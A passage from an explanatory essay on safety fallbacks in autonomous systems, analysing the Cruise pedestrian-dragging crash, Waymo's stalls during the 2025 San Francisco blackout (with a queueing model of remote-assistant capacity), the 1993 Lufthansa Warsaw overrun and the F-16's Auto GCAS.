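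A monitor that was not designed to detect pedestrians triggered the second stop. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned faster than the others, and the software treated the difference as a malfunction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor still took four seconds from the start of the pull-over to detect the problem, and the car took another three to stop.

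Koopman mainly criticizes the fallback for moving the car again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. He argues that the car had enough information to suspect it had hit a pedestrian, and should not have moved until a person approved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions.

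Koopman and Exponent seem to disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Koopman writes that it had time to stop if it had reacted immediately. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to order braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane, so Koopman's "immediately" would have to mean with no reaction time. Koopman has better support for his claim that the car should have treated a collision in the next lane as a warning. The car kept its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her, and then gently accelerated.

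### When a whole fleet waits for an answer

The woman would probably not have been dragged if the car had waited for a person to confirm its next move. Two years later, the same precaution helped to block streets across San Francisco. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until they get an answer.

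In a filing to the same regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. They had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these, the car resumed driving by itself.

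Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of those stops. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So most crossings probably went well, and the trouble came from the minority of cars that stopped to send requests at the same time.

A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, each car sends a request after *τ* minutes of driving on average, and *n* assistants take *s* minutes each to answer one. The assistants can answer *n*/*s* requests per minute, which is enough to keep *nτ*/*s* cars moving. If the fleet is larger than that, the other cars stand still:

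cars standing still ≈ *N* − *nτ*/*s*

With 800 cars, 40 assistants and one minute per answer, the results are:

| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Time until a car gets its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | About 26 | 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |

The assistants work at the same speed in every row of the table, and tripling how often cars request help is enough to stop half the fleet. The table's figures are not Waymo's. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars.

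The model also leaves out surrounding traffic. Stopping is usually safe for a single car because other drivers can go around it, but going around gets harder with each car that stops. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as independent. The safety check in Azure's July outage also wrongly treated each network device as independent.

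Proving that each car stops safely would therefore not have helped. Waymo has not published a formal proof of this logic, and a useful one would have to cover the fleet, the assistants and the traffic together. It would also need an assumption about how many cars send requests for help at once, and the power cut made that number unusually high.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo was in its way. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. One public transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. The same surge also overloaded Waymo's hotline, another fallback. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

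Most reports reached the city between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but could not clear cars that were already stuck. Waymo also let trips in progress continue so that passengers would reach their destinations.

SFMTA found 42 reports involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to write reports, but says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. SFCTA seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

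### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as being in a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. In the model, this raises *τ*. Waymo is also removing some of the checks it introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without those checks, but Waymo has not said how many of the crossings involved a remote assistant.

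The blackout setting won't help in an emergency that poses different problems. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), said regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

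On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. A stopped electric car's computers and sensors keep using its battery, so it can stay safely stopped for only a limited time.

On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and in the middle of the road. The company paused its service in the city. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Even after a software update, another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In circuit-breaker terms, driving into the water was a missed trip. Some of the November stops may have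 been false trips, depending on how deep the water was.

### Warsaw, 1993: an aircraft that did not count as landed

In an aircraft, a rule that guards strictly against one error can cause the opposite error. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, the plane's logic blocked its most effective means of slowing down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

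An airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway) and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. In 1991, a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed during a climb over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's designers therefore required evidence of a landing first:

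- spoilers allowed ↔ (left leg loaded ∧ right leg loaded) ∨ wheels turning faster than 72 knots
- reversers allowed ↔ left leg loaded ∧ right leg loaded

A main landing gear leg counted as loaded when it carried at least 6.3 tonnes. The pilots could not override either condition.

The crew landed with the right wing low, the normal technique for the crosswind they expected. They had also added speed because of a warning about sudden wind changes, but the wind was now behind them.

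1. The right leg touched down about 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left leg was still in the air, so the first condition was false.
2. The tyres slid on a film of water and did not spin up, so the second condition was false too.
3. The left leg touched down about nine seconds later, at around 1,525 m. Only then did the logic allow the spoilers and reversers.
4. The wheel brakes took several more seconds to become effective on the wet surface, and the rest of the runway was too short.

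The logic followed its requirement throughout. A model checker could have tried every combination of the three signals and confirmed that neither system ever deploys without the required evidence. The fault was in the requirement, which treated these signals as equivalent to being on the ground. The signals are good evidence of a landing, but on a wet runway in a crosswind, an aircraft can be on the ground without triggering them.

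The requirement also covered only one of the two dangers. The designers had ensured something close to □(in the air → no reversers), in the notation used earlier. They also needed a liveness property with a deadline, such as the spoilers and reversers becoming available within two seconds of touchdown. To prove this from the same rule, an engineer would have had to assume that both landing gear legs touch down at nearly the same time or that the wheels spin up quickly. Writing down that assumption might have prompted someone to ask about crosswind landings on a wet runway.

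The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause because the pilots could have abandoned the approach. They listed the design of the braking logic as a factor that limited what the crew could do afterwards. Airbus later lowered the load on the landing gear that counts as a landing. This change allows the system to detect a light touchdown sooner, but it makes no difference while one landing gear leg is still in the air.

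### Automatic rescues in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in autumn 2014, is the best-known success for this kind of fallback. The primary controller is a human pilot rather than an AI, but the design resembles the switching rule for learned controllers, which does not depend on who or what gives the commands.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious student could not respond to the automatic warnings to pull up or to the instructor, who radioed three orders to recover from another aircraft. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft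 less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, the aircraft would have hit the ground roughly three seconds later.

The system repeats the same few steps throughout a flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and direction from the navigation system, and the height of the ground ahead from a stored map.
2. It simulates the recovery it would fly now, which is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up hard.
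3. It compares the simulated path with the terrain, with a margin for errors.
4. If there is only just enough room left, it takes the controls and flies the recovery.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it gives control back to the pilot.

A rough calculation shows how late it can act. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle *θ* with speed *v*, needs *t* seconds to level its wings, and can then curve its path upwards with acceleration *a*. If its speed stays the same, it loses a height of about

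*vt* sin *θ* + *v*²(1 − cos *θ*)/*a*

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 800 feet per second needs about 2,020 feet of height to recover, assuming it takes one second to roll and pulls up with an acceleration of four times gravity. At that height, it is 3.6 seconds from hitting level ground. If it is flying 10 percent faster than the computer's estimate, it needs another 360 feet, which the margin must cover.

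Acting this late is also the main protection against nuisance activations. A pilot who is awake and has seen the ground will normally have pulled up already, so the system rarely interferes with a flight that was going to be safe. A larger margin would allow for bigger errors in the map, but the system would also activate during deliberate low flying. The developers ranked not interfering above preventing collisions, so they accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes. The pilot can override a recovery, and the system is on standby while the landing gear is down, because every landing looks like a collision with the ground.

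Handing control back to the pilot is easier than handing it back to a robot that may drive straight back towards the same wall. The system doesn't need to confirm that the pilot has woken up, because it keeps checking and can pull up again if the aircraft starts another dive.

Auto GCAS had saved about a dozen pilots, according to counts published in the early 2020s. Counting a rescue requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is fairly certain when the pilot was unconscious and less certain when the pilot was merely slow to react. The counts also leave out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system did not prevent, so they do not give a success rate. Still, the rescues are stronger evidence than a simulation because each pilot was in a real dive. The developers relied mainly on simulation and flight tests to show that the system was safe, and its record can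 be explained without a formal proof.

Auto GCAS also had a much easier problem than the robotaxis. It deals with one hazard, the ground, which does not move and which surveyors have mapped. Cruise's software had to determine what was underneath the car, which no map could show. Decades of flight tests have measured how an F-16 responds to its controls, whereas the braking car in the earlier example had to estimate how slippery the road was. An Auto GCAS recovery takes a few seconds, so small errors have little time to grow, and it usually ends with the aircraft in clear air. Auto GCAS could still fail, as the braking car did on the wet road, if its model of the aircraft or the terrain were badly wrong.
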